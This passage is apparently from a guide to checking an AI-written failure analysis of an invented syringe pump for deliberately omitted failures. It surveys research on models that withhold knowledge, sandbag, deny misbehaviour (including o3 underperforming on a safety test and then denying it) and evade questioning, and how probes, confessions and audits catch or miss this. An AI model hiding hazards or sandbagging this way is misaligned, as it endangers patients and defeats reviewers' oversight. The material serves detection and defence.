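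Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. This is a good reason to ask the closed questions after the open one stops producing anything. A model that omits the silent alarm from a general critique may still identify it when asked about one function in one phase of use.

### Asking what the model left out

A reviewer who suspects withholding will probably learn very little by asking the model about its habits, such as whether it would leave out a failure mode that could delay approval. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about their own behaviour, when given only a description of a situation, with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, or almost none, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

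Indirect questions did somewhat better. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the model had to choose between two situations, and to 0.16 when the question was about a generic subject instead of the model itself. The generic wording also removed most of the understatement. For the pump, the reviewer could ask which failure modes an engineer in a hurry would be most likely to leave out of this FMEA. Both correlations are still weak, so the answers are only suggestions of where to look.

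Asking a model what it did in a finished piece of work is more promising than asking what it would do. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI reported on training models to write a "confession" after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession was separate from the reward for the task, and the trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. Willison (2026) quotes an essay in which members of the OpenAI team compare the method to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated keeps the reward from cheating and can earn another by reporting it.

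OpenAI's confession prompt has the model list the instructions its answer should have followed, stated and implied, then assess how well it followed each one and point out any uncertainties. A reviewer can use the same kind of prompt with a model that hasn't been trained to confess. For the pump, going through the ground rules one by one could reveal an assumption in the analysis that the alarm always has power.

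It's less clear that confession training makes a model more honest. OpenAI's model already confessed fairly well before the training. In confessions that missed something, the team found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions, either before or after training. The training may mainly have made the confessions more thorough. That would be useful against low effort, but the results are little help in predicting how a model with something to hide would respond.

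The same reviewer may later have to deal with such a model, and two other projects from November 2025 are more relevant to that case. Anthropic compared techniques for getting honest answers from models that researchers had made dishonest. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* gives the results for 32 of them. On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. The best single technique, further training on honest answers to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception, raised this to 52%. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, which still left about a third of the responses dishonest.

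Anthropic's researchers also tried to detect the lies. Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false scored 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, which used a model with the extra honesty training as the classifier, scored 0.88. More elaborate techniques, including some that used a model's internal activity, did worse than asking the model to classify its own statements.

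*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether a model can learn to own up, using short exchanges in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then answers a follow-up such as "Were you telling the truth in your previous response?" After training on 770 examples, GPT-4.1 also admitted to hidden objectives in much more complicated tasks. Its F1 score for revealing whether it had a hidden objective rose from 0 to 0.98, and questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model still pursued the hidden objectives, because the training changed only what it said about them afterwards. The objectives were also written in its instructions, which makes them easier to report than a habit it picked up in training.

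A pump manufacturer usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can ask the supplier whether the model has had this kind of training. *Split Personality Training* describes a variant that keeps the honest reporter in a small add-on, which is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the add-on can't change how the model writes an FMEA.

### Models that really do withhold facts

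Researchers deliberately built most of these models to be dishonest, and such models may reveal what they withhold too easily or too rarely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses models that Chinese developers trained to censor certain political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for example, the Qwen3 models often give false answers or leave out key facts, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge.

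The team wrote 90 questions on censored topics and collected more than 1,500 facts that complete answers could contain. One of the most reliable techniques for getting truthful answers was to put 16 unrelated questions, each with a truthful answer, before the real question. Another was to have the model continue a piece of text instead of replying in a chat. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the censored models did surprisingly well, almost matching an uncensored model. No technique got rid of all the false answers.

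A reviewer can use several of these ideas without special access. The prompt could begin with examples from earlier reviews in which someone asked about a gap and got a frank answer. A separate session could then judge whether each answer is truthful. Casademunt and colleagues also pooled ten answers to each question to see which facts came up in any of them. A reviewer can do the same with little effort by asking the author model ten times how the pump could fail to call the staff.

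These results may overstate how well questioning would work on a model that consistently withholds information, because the team preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused.

### Scoring the answers

A model that agrees with every suggestion would admit every real failure mode, but its answers would be worthless because it would admit impossible ones too. Asking the model that wrote the analysis about the impossible failures measures how far it agrees with suggestions regardless of whether they are true.

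Suppose the reviewer's closed questions include 30 real failures, which other methods have already confirmed and which have no row, and 30 that the design rules out. The model answers yes to 24 of the real ones (80%) and 9 of the impossible ones (30%). These figures are invented. Now the reviewer asks about a cell where they think there is a 10% chance of a real failure, and the model answers yes. By Bayes' rule,

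P(real | yes) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%.

The failure is now more than twice as likely to be real as before, but it is still probably not real. If the model answers no, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.02 / 0.65, or about 3%.

The pump's grid had 38 blank cells that needed analysis. If each has a 10% chance of hiding a real failure, about four of them do. The reviewer can expect about 13 "yes" answers, three of them correct, and 25 "no" answers, one of them wrong. These answers help the reviewer decide which cells to analyse first, but they don't justify skipping the 25 cells that got a "no", because the wrong "no" might be for the silent alarm.

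The 30% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 30 impossible failures. Nine out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of false agreement from about 17% to 48%. A yes would be right about 35% of the time at the low end of that range and about 16% of the time at the high end. The reviewer can narrow the range by adding more impossible failures, which are easy to write.

The impossible failures that the reviewer asks about have to sound plausible. If the reviewer asks whether the pump's propeller could ice up, almost any model will answer no, and its rate of false agreement will look lower than it is. Similar devices are a good source of plausible failures. For example, some infusion pumps squeeze the tubing with rollers, so the reviewer could ask about a roller failure in this pump, which has none. Other questions can come from details of the design. The reviewer could ask whether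 pressure in the line might push the plunger backwards after a power cut, if the lead screw's thread is too shallow to let that happen. An engineer should first check that each failure really is impossible, since one that keeps appearing in the model's answers may be real.

Asking for a mechanism should make a yes more informative. If the reviewer counts only answers that name the parts involved and match the circuit diagram, the model might get credit for 24 real failures but only three impossible ones. A yes that counts would then raise the 10% to 47%. The reviewer has to score all 60 answers by the same rule, preferably without knowing which failures are real.

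A second yes from the fresh copy adds less than it seems to, because copies of the same model share most of their mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, agreement would raise the original 10% to 44%, but the true figure is probably much closer to 23%. The fresh copy is more useful when it disagrees. If it describes the silent alarm in detail and the author model denies it, the denial is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

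### A test with models that held back

The scores rely on the author model treating unknown failures the same way as the 30 known ones. A model that withholds failures on purpose might treat them differently. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* mentions a case where OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation, then denied it when asked.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows how hard it can be to tell which models are holding back. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on certain tasks, and the other three were harmless. Some models, including harmless ones, also had odd habits meant to confuse investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had prepared them.

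In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours and relied mostly on prompting the models and reading their output. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release.

Cedar was hard to catch because its trainers had taught it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. The investigators tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, to see which models would suddenly improve, but harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did. Trying to get confessions directly worked no better, because the sandbagging models didn't incriminate themselves more often than the others.

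One of the false alarms involved Yew, a harmless small model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected it to be more capable because of its size, so they took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. An FMEA reviewer who expects a leading model to know everything about pumps could likewise mistake its ignorance for deliberate error.

An earlier practice round with simpler models went better. Reading the output exposed one of the two sandbagging models, and prompting the other raised moderate suspicion of it. There were no false alarms. Questioning may therefore be able to detect clumsy withholding.

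The investigators also used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on cases where a model was told to be honest or dishonest. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, and relying on them would have improved the investigators' verdicts. But the probes also reacted to a harmless habit of using double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The investigators didn't trust them enough to overrule the other evidence. A pump company that uses a model over the internet can't run probes, because it doesn't have access to the model's internals.

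In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained four of the five on a single correct answer to a task and checked whether performance on similar tasks jumped, but had no time to train the fifth, Yew. The training exposed Cedar. Later analysis showed that it would also have exposed Oak, with a gain of about 35 percentage points on the one kind of task where Oak held back, but the team ran out of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes gained too. One improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. The final verdicts were right for two of the five models.

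For an FMEA, recovering the missing rows matters more than deciding whether the model was dishonest, so those false alarms are less of a problem. But training requires a correct answer, and nobody has a complete FMEA for a new pump. The company could train the model on one for an older pump, checked against years of incident reports, but Oak didn't improve on its weak task after training on other tasks. A model that withholds failures only in new designs might not improve either. All the tasks also had clear right answers, and the investigators expect sandbagging to be harder to detect in open-ended work.

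### Training with imperfect examples

Since a perfect example is unlikely to exist, a company might try training the model on imperfect ones. Ryd and colleagues (2026) worked on a method of this kind, which Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, describe as training on weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. For the pump, engineers could supply the incomplete FMEAs they would have written themselves, then reward the model for every additional failure mode they can confirm. They would hope that the examples stop the model from withholding what it knows and that the rewards lead it to report failure modes they don't know about.

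This could fail in two obvious ways. The engineers may reward rows that only sound convincing, or the model may withhold so consistently that it never produces the row about the alarm, which leaves nothing to reward. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises the second possibility as a general weakness of using reinforcement learning against sandbagging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested other techniques for getting truthful answers on tasks that people can't check, and none worked reliably across three realistic difficulties.

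Tan's team instead edited models' internal activity as they answered questions. The team made three small models sandbag, getting science questions wrong unless certain conditions applied. In 28 of 33 runs, changing one internal signal at a single layer restored the lost ability, typically 96% of it. The edit failed at every layer against a fourth method of inducing sandbagging. To find the signal, the team needed paired records of each model answering honestly and dishonestly. A reviewer who already knew when the author model was being honest would need the technique much less.

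Results like these depend on how researchers made the models misbehave. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that many models built to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say, which makes lie detectors' successes and failures hard to interpret. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that on new kinds of lie, specially trained detectors barely beat ordinary models with a suitable prompt, and larger ordinary models often beat the detectors. A reviewer without a special detector may therefore lose little by prompting an ordinary model instead.

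*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to safety reviews. It found that questioning could recover withheld findings from some models, but that a model trained to keep withholding them resisted questioning.

### What to do with a yes or a no

An admission is useful even from a model that is dishonest about other things, because it gives the reviewer something to test. If the author model agrees that the alarm can go silent, somebody can find the alarm's power supply on the circuit diagram, run a prototype's battery flat and listen. The result doesn't depend on whether the model was honest, guessing or being agreeable. The new row in the FMEA should cite the diagram and the test as evidence, but not the model's agreement.

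A denial gives the reviewer nothing to test. In the invented scoring, a "no" lowered the chance of a real failure from 10% to 3%, but that assumed the model acknowledged unknown failures as often as known ones. If it denied every real failure of the kind in question but still only 70% of the impossible ones, a "no" would raise the chance to about 14%. The reviewer can't tell from the answer which case applies. A blank cell should therefore stay open after a denial until someone has analysed it or recorded a reason from the design for ruling it out.

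## Testing the design instead of the document

When the author model rules out a failure, the reviewer can often check by fault injection, which means forcing one part of a simulation or prototype into a faulty state and recording what the pump does. The result depends on the design, so it can expose a failure mode that the author model missed or deliberately left out.

### Fault injection step by step

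The reviewer first defines harm in terms a computer can check. For the invented syringe pump, one limit might be that the patient never gets over 20% more drug than intended in any ten-minute period. Another might be that an alarm sounds within 30 seconds whenever the infusion stops.

The next step is to list the parts and the faulty states to force them into. As with the grid, the parts should come from the parts list, not the FMEA. For the faulty states, the reviewer can use a software library. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, tested an electric bike with a commercial library that can make a signal noisy, freeze it at zero or another value, multiply, shift or delay it, or reverse or remove its sign.

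The engineers then simulate the pump without faults in each relevant situation, such as starting an infusion or changing a syringe. They repeat each run with one fault at a time and compare the results. *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2014) describes how software can make the comparison. Each function has a trigger and an effect. For the alarm, the trigger is the infusion stopping and the effect is a sound. The alarm has failed if it doesn't sound when the infusion stops, and it has behaved unexpectedly if it sounds during a normal infusion. Whenever a fault makes a function do worse than in the fault-free run, the engineers have a candidate row.

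Finally, the reviewer looks for each result in the FMEA, which may have a row with the right effect, a row with the wrong effect, or no row.

### A pressure sensor that lags

In this invented case, the pump's drive has some slack after a nurse changes the syringe. The controller takes up the slack by running the motor at 300 ml an hour until the pressure in the line rises, which shows that the plunger has started to push drug out. It then slows to the rate the nurse set, here 1 ml an hour. If the pressure hasn't risen after four seconds, the controller stops the motor and sounds the alarm. In the simulation, the motor takes up the slack in one second.

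| Forced state of the pressure sensor | Result after a syringe change | Extra drug | Row in the FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Motor runs fast for 1 second | None | Not needed |
| Reads too low by a fixed amount | Same, because the reading still rises | None | Yes, for its effect when the line is blocked |
| Noisy | Noise looks like a rise, so the motor slows early and the first drug arrives up to 5 minutes late | None | No |
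| Stuck at a normal reading | Motor runs fast for 4 seconds, then stops with an alarm | 0.25 ml | No |
| Lags by 2 seconds | Motor runs fast for 3 seconds, then the infusion continues with no alarm | 0.17 ml | No |

The lagging sensor causes two extra seconds of fast running, which deliver 300 / 3,600 × 2 ≈ 0.17 ml. The patient should get that much in ten minutes and instead gets it in two seconds. The stuck sensor causes a larger overdose, but its alarm brings a nurse.

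The FMEA treats the sensor only as a part that detects blocked lines. A two-second delay hardly matters for that job, because at the set rate the pump delivers less than a thousandth of a millilitre in that time. A reviewer who thought of a slow sensor would probably have ruled it out. The sensor also has a second job that is hard to find in the controller's software, and the test reveals it without anyone reading the code.

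Whether a fault looks harmful depends on its size. The standard delay in the e-bike library is one time step. If the pump's simulation moves in steps of a hundredth of a second, that delay would add less than 0.001 ml to the dose and look harmless. By trying several delays, the reviewer finds that the dose breaks the 20% limit once the delay exceeds 0.4 seconds, which gives the designers a requirement for the sensor.

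The fault also has to be present when the nurse changes the syringe. In the e-bike tool, a fault that starts under a certain condition disappears by default when the condition ends, as if a broken sensor had repaired itself. Bombarda and colleagues at first overlooked the setting that prevents this.

Before adding the new row, someone should delay the signal on a prototype and weigh what comes out of the line.

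### Generating the table from a model

Fault injection covers only the situations somebody chose to simulate. A model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach, can cover the rest. In *Experience with fault injection experiments for FMEA* (2011), Grunske, Winter and colleagues added faults to models of three systems, wrote the safety requirements as logical formulas, and used a model checker to look for violations. For each violation it finds, the checker produces an example of the events that lead to the hazard, which an analyst can turn into a row in the FMEA. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes a tool that adds faults from a library to a design model and generates both FMEA tables and fault trees.

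*Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) sorts these methods by how they connect faults to the design. Some put faults directly into the design model, so the effects spread along the same paths as normal signals. Others add separate descriptions of faulty behaviour to the design model, and others have safety engineers build their own model with the same structure. The first approach stays closest to the design but is the least flexible, because it can express only deviations from normal behaviour. For example, if cleaning fluid drips from the pump's sensor onto a circuit board, the design model may have no connection that carries that effect.

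In *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015) searched exhaustively for combinations, drawn from 11 possible component failures, that could leave an Airbus A320 with fewer than two of its three hydraulic circuits working. Their program looked for single failures first, then pairs, then groups of three and so on, and skipped any group that contained a smaller one it had already found. No single failure was enough, but the program found five pairs, ten groups of three and six groups of four. The search covered all 2,048 combinations and took 13 minutes on a notebook computer.

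The search is exhaustive in the sense that, if Φ is the set of faults in the model and n is the largest number allowed at once, it finds every group of up to n faults from Φ that can violate a stated requirement in that model. This relative completeness can serve as a premise in a safety argument, but it doesn't extend to faults outside Φ, connections missing from the model or harms that no requirement covers. Even an exhaustive search will miss the overdose if Φ includes a pressure sensor that reads too low but not one that lags, or if the only requirement is that the alarm sounds when the line is blocked.

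Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay explicitly assume that the analyst has already identified the failure modes and that the failures are independent, leaving common causes for a later analysis. The second assumption could make the silent alarm look much less likely than it is. If the motor and the alarm have separate power supplies in the model, the pump stops silently only when both supplies fail, but in the real design one flat battery is enough.

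Automation can also remove a step that once revealed missing faults. According to *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, most automatic methods drop the backward reasoning that analysts do when they draw a fault tree by hand, and do not replace it.

### Comparisons with what people wrote or expected

The e-bike study is the most recent comparison, although the bike had no earlier FMEA. Bombarda and colleagues identified 15 faults, dropped two that the controller's designer considered unrealistic, and asked the designer to predict the effects of the other 13. The simulation contradicted or added to five of the predictions. In one case, the designer expected the motor to keep accelerating if the controller's output froze. The simulated bike did accelerate, to about 40 km/h against a legal limit of 25, but it also braked sharply without a command from the rider.

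An FMEA based on the designer's predictions would therefore have listed a wrong or incomplete effect in 5 of 13 rows. None of the five was an omitted fault, because the team had chosen the faults beforehand. But building the fault models led the designer to think of others, including battery degradation and faults in the inverter, which supplies current to the motor.

The designer rated a delayed speed sensor 1 out of 5 for both plausibility and frequency, and the simulation confirmed that the delay would only slow the bike's response, as predicted. The lag in the pump is dangerous because of how the pump's design uses its sensor. A reviewer shouldn't drop a type of fault just because it did little harm in another product.

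*An evaluation of failure modes and effects analysis generation method* (Teoh and Case, 2005) tested FMEA-generating software on two radio designs and three manufacturing processes at a Motorola factory in Malaysia. The software splits old failure records into causes and effects and recombines them. For example, it can combine a record that a burnt fuse stops a motor with a record that a circuit board stays put when nothing conveys it, and infer that a burnt fuse leaves the board in place. The final FMEAs had 240 rows, compared with 163 in the original records.

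Up to 77 rows were therefore new, including 21 for a process with no original records. A person had to filter the software's output, since only 436 of the 598 rows it generated were valid. Of the rows based on the same part, 97% were valid, compared with only 41% of those borrowed from related parts. The software also had the original records as input, so the study can't show how many of the recorded failures it would have missed without them.

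In other cases, researchers have checked only whether the generated analysis agrees with a manual one. Younus and colleagues describe a 2020 tool that generates FMEAs and fault trees from design diagrams. Its developers confirmed its accuracy by comparing its output with manual analyses. Such a check can't reveal a failure missing from both. In the 1985 Finnish comparison, the generated fault trees left out dangerous deviations that people had found with HAZOP.

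None of these figures measures how many failures each approach finds alone. That would require one team to write an FMEA while another ran the injections, and a third to then match the results.

Some evidence suggests that injected faults resemble real ones. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes 2,146 fault injections into a surgical robot's software, based on 45 scenarios from a hazard analysis. Most had no visible effect or left incomplete records. Some of the others caused hazards that the robot's safety mechanisms didn't detect, and the researchers found similar events in real incident reports.

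### Simulation or hardware, and which faults to try

A simulation is cheap, safe and easy to repeat, but a prototype includes physical effects that nobody modelled. Hardware tests can also lose evidence. In the surgical robot tests, some faults made the system hang or crash before it had recorded their effects.

Engineers can also use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real controller to a simulation of everything around it. Abboush (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, used language models to write fault tests for car software from its safety requirements, then ran them on such a system. This saves work, but if a requirement is missing, no test is written for it. The pump's requirements might well cover blocked lines but not the fast running after a syringe change.

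Language models can also write the faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares this with a rule-based tool on OpenStack, a cloud computing system. The rule-based tool deleted function calls with certain names, while the language model rewrote the surrounding error handling in a way that no existing rule covered. But a language model may change several things at once, or produce a different fault the next time it is asked. A reviewer who uses a second AI system to suggest faults in the pump's software should keep the exact altered code so that others can repeat the test.

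It makes sense to test single faults first and then combinations of faults that share a cause, such as electrical noise from the motor that reaches several wires. The e-bike tool couldn't apply the same fault to several signals, so Bombarda and colleagues had to add a block to the design model. A reviewer should check the tool for limits like this before concluding that shared causes are harmless.

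Covering the possible situations usually takes more testing than covering the possible faults. VALU3S's *Optimize Fault Injection Experiments Using Model-Based Mutation Testing* explains that the number of possible faults grows in proportion to a system's size, but the number of situations tends to grow exponentially. For a self-driving car, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) estimates that trying 41 types of fault in each of 2,400 driving scenes would take 615 days, at nine minutes per test. The researchers instead used a statistical model to select scenes that were safe without the fault and likely to become unsafe with it.

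Random testing would be a slow way to find the pump's overdose. If each run simulates 24 hours with one syringe change, and the sensor lags for one minute at a random time, the lag would overlap the fast running in only about one run in 1,400. A reviewer can do much better by injecting faults during changes, such as a new syringe, a cleared blockage or a switch to battery power.

According to *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021), methods that run large numbers of simulations with random settings can't guarantee that every relevant fault is injected, so they can't replace FMEA or fault trees.

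### When the simulation is wrong

The author model may have written the simulation as well as the design and the FMEA. If it assumed the alarm always has power, the simulated alarm will sound even when the battery is flat. A model that left the alarm row out of the FMEA on purpose could build the same error into the simulation. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, warn that a decision based on a grossly wrong model of a system will also be grossly wrong.

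Someone else should therefore build the simulation, working from the circuit diagram and the parts list, and run the controller's real software in it unchanged. If that costs too much, the reviewer can repeat a sample of the tests on a prototype. A flat battery is a good condition to include because it takes little skill to set up.

A simulation built from the FMEA, like Jun and colleagues' engine model, would inherit the FMEA's gaps and so could not reveal them. If the FMEA omits the connection between the battery and the alarm, the simulation will omit it too, and no injected fault can pass between them.

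An odd result may also come from a mistake in the simulation. When Bombarda and colleagues added noise to the sensor that tracks the e-bike motor's position, the designer expected very high currents and a stalled motor. Instead, the simulation stopped with an error because the sensor's signal had dropped to 0 and the simulated inverter accepted only values from 1 to 6. The designer hadn't considered invalid values. A reviewer who gets an error like this should repair the simulation and also find out what the real part would do with the same input.

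Many simulations leave out heat, wear and friction. Fault injection partly makes up for this, because the reviewer can force the sensor to read too low without simulating the cleaning fluid that causes the error. But some failures depend on the missing physics. If the simulated plunger always moves smoothly, the simulation can't show a rubber seal sticking at a low dose rate, which might happen on the first day of testing real hardware.

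Simulations also tend to leave out users. The reviewer can script a nurse's mistakes, such as loading the wrong size of syringe, but only the ones somebody thinks of. Measuring how quickly a tired nurse responds to an alarm requires trials with real nurses. Some hazards involve no fault, such as a pump that resumes at the last patient's dose rate. The tests will reveal this hazard only if a fault-free run includes a change of patient.

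### Designs that the reviewer can't follow

Bozzano and Villafiorita write in *The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform* that manual FMEAs and fault trees rely on an engineer's ability to foresee how the system will behave. This is already difficult for some systems that people designed. Jahanian and McIver (2020) write in *Reasoning with failures* that the software protecting power plants and similar sites is often too complicated to analyse by hand, so safety analyses don't accurately capture its effects. An AI-designed controller could be even harder to predict, especially if the only explanation of it comes from the author model.

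Fault injection requires much less understanding. A reviewer who doesn't know why the motor runs fast after a syringe change can still delay the sensor's signal, measure the dose and see that it is too high. They need a list of faults, a range of situations and limits on what is acceptable, which they can put together from the parts list, the hospital ward and the patient's needs. A measured overdose is also much harder for the author model to explain away than a reviewer's suspicion.

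Repairing the design does require understanding, and a repair can create new failure modes. Vesely and colleagues advise treating a changed design as a new system that needs its own analysis. The author model might propose cutting the pump's time limit for fast running from four seconds to one and a half. That would reduce the overdose, but a syringe with two seconds of slack would then trigger a false alarm and stop the pump every time. The reviewer should rerun every test after each change, including those the pump has already passed.

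## Testing whether the review would notice a missing row

After the grid, the second analysis and the fault injection, somebody still has to read the final FMEA and decide whether anything important is missing. A company can test how reliable that judgment is by deleting some confirmed rows from an FMEA, giving the shortened table to reviewers who don't know which rows are gone, and counting how many of the deleted rows they report as missing.

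### Error seeding in software

The idea comes from software testing. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits it to H. D. Mills, who suggested adding known errors to a program before testing it. If testers find s of the S seeded errors and also n real ones, and real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, then

n / N = s / S, so N = n × S / s,

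where N is the number of real errors the program had at the start. The number still in it is N − n. This is the capture-recapture formula with the seeded errors in place of one analyst's list. In a practice problem from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded errors and 219 real ones. The program therefore started with about 300 real errors and still has about 81.

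With smaller numbers, the estimate is very unstable. The Air Force report gives the example of a program with 80 real errors and 20 seeded ones. If a tester finds 25 errors and six of them are seeded, the formula gives an estimate of 63 real errors. If five of the 25 are seeded, the estimate is 80, and if four are, it is 105. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for such estimates.

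The main assumption, that seeded and real errors are equally easy to find, is a bigger problem. The Air Force report says that any tester seems to find some errors quickly, while other errors are consistently hard to find. As with capture-recapture, this makes the estimate too low.

### What a clean review of the pump is worth

Suppose the syringe pump's FMEA has 100 confirmed rows. (The pump's figures in this section are invented.) The company makes five copies, deletes four different rows from each, and gives each copy to a different reviewer. Deleting all 20 rows from one copy might make the gaps too obvious. A sixth reviewer gets the full table, to show how often reviewers report gaps that aren't there.

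The five reviewers notice 7 of the 20 deletions, a detection rate of 35%. With so few deletions, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 57%. The same rate with 200 deletions would narrow the interval to 29% to 42%, but the company would need far more confirmed rows, perhaps from its older pumps.

Now suppose that a similar reviewer checks the real table and reports nothing missing. Beforehand, the company thought there was a 50% chance that the table lacked one serious row. If reviewers never raise false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

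P(row missing | nothing reported) = (0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 39%.

The clean review has lowered the chance of a serious gap from 50% to 39%. At the ends of the interval, it would be 45% or 30%. The company has learned very little, even if the reviewer spent a week checking the table.

If the reviewer reports real omissions, the seeding formula gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Three confirmed omissions at a 35% detection rate suggest about six more, but the uncertainty in the rate alone means the number could be anywhere from 2 to 14.

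### Why repeating the review may not help much

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that deleted entries from a hazard analysis or a safety argument and measured whether reviewers noticed. The closest evidence comes from software documents.

In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) had an AI agent remove three agreed decisions from each of 47 software designs but leave in the parts of the design those decisions affected. For example, one design still required the software to log events but no longer included the decision to switch off writing to disk during tests. An AI reviewer that saw only the document noticed 62.4% of these omissions.

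The reviewer checked each document three times. It noticed 79 of the 141 omissions every time, 19 once or twice, and 43 never. Together, the three reviews found 70% of the omissions. They would have found about 95% if the reviewer had been equally likely to notice every omission on every attempt. The pump's 35% may likewise mean that reviewers nearly always notice some kinds of omission and almost never notice others. If so, two more reviews of the same kind would add little.

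A five-stage review process released by Google didn't help either. It found 53.9% of the omissions and took about five times as long as a single review.

Giving the reviewer more information did help. When the same model also received a conversation in which the designers had agreed on each decision, it noticed 94.8%. Farrag had these conversations scripted so that the designers stated every decision clearly, which real designers may not do. The pump's reviewer could still ask for the record of the design session, which might include a failure that the table omits, but only if someone raised it in the session.

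### Reviewing with and without the grid

The same test can show whether the grid is worth the effort. The company gives the five shortened copies to new reviewers, who build a grid before reading the table. They notice 15 of the 20 deletions, or 75%, with an interval of about 53% to 89%. At that rate, a review that finds nothing missing would lower the chance of a serious gap from 50% to 20%.

These reviewers have to build the grid from the parts list, because a grid based on the full FMEA would reveal the deleted rows. The company should also check which deletions left a blank cell. Suppose that 12 of the deleted rows were alone in their cells and the other eight shared a cell with another row, and that the reviewers noticed 11 of the 12 but only four of the eight, whose cells still looked full.

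A form that reviewers filled in line by line had a similar effect in an experiment on security requirements. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues asked 56 computer science students to find 14 seeded defects, four of them omissions. The comparison groups had a published list of basic security requirements, while the other students had a form with a line for each relevant requirement and a column for marking it as omitted.

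Across three trials, the typical student with the form found 54% to 69% of all the defects, compared with 23% to 38% in the comparison groups. For omissions alone, the figures were 92.4% with the form and 32.2% in a comparison group. Part of the gain may have come from the form being shorter, since it left out requirements that didn't apply. Every seeded omission was also an item on the list, so the students didn't have to think of any omissions themselves.

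Reviewers do much worse when they have to come up with the missing items themselves. In *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues (2015) took a software specification and removed every event that could interrupt a user's task, such as an expired credit card. Reviewers then had an hour to list the events that belonged there. On average, students found 26% with HAZOP guide words and 17% without, while professionals found 19% and 15%.

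These percentages cover only the part of the specification that each reviewer reached. Reviewers with guide words worked more slowly, so those without them may have found more events in total during the hour. A company comparing two ways of reviewing an FMEA should therefore give everyone time to finish, and record how long they took.

Teams, like people working alone, can have low detection rates. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave nine teams a document with known faults and reported a low detection rate.

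### How to delete a row

Deleting a row from the table is rarely enough to mimic a real omission. If the company deletes the row about the pressure sensor reading too low, the test plan may still include a check of the sensor's zero point after cleaning, and the fault tree may still show the sensor as a reason a blocked line could go undetected. Either would give a reviewer an easy clue that a real omission might not leave, especially if the model that wrote the table also wrote those documents.

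The clinical notes that Fox and colleagues edited had the same problem. The team mapped 1,791 facts and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. Making the map was itself error-prone, and a second model corrected it for 23% of the facts. Even with the map, 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely failed at least one of four checks. In terms of an FMEA, the checks are:

- The failure mode no longer appears anywhere in the analysis (29 failures).
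- Everything that the editor removed was about that failure mode (15 failures).
- No other failure mode disappeared along with it (18 failures).
- The documents read as if the row had never existed (28 failures).

Many of the failures on the two middle checks came from trying to remove several facts at once, so it's best to delete rows that describe a single failure mode, and to have someone other than the editor do the checking.

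The editor should also renumber the rows, correct any totals and remove the file's change history. If the row numbers jump from 41 to 43, a reviewer can tell that a row is missing without knowing anything about pumps. Chen and colleagues make a related point about lists in general, that knowing the total can show you something is missing but not what it is.

The design documents should stay as they are, because a reviewer of a real FMEA would have them. But they can still hint at the deleted row. If the designers added a seal around the sensor because of that row, the reviewer may see the seal and wonder what it's for. Deleting rows that haven't yet led to a safeguard makes the test fairer.

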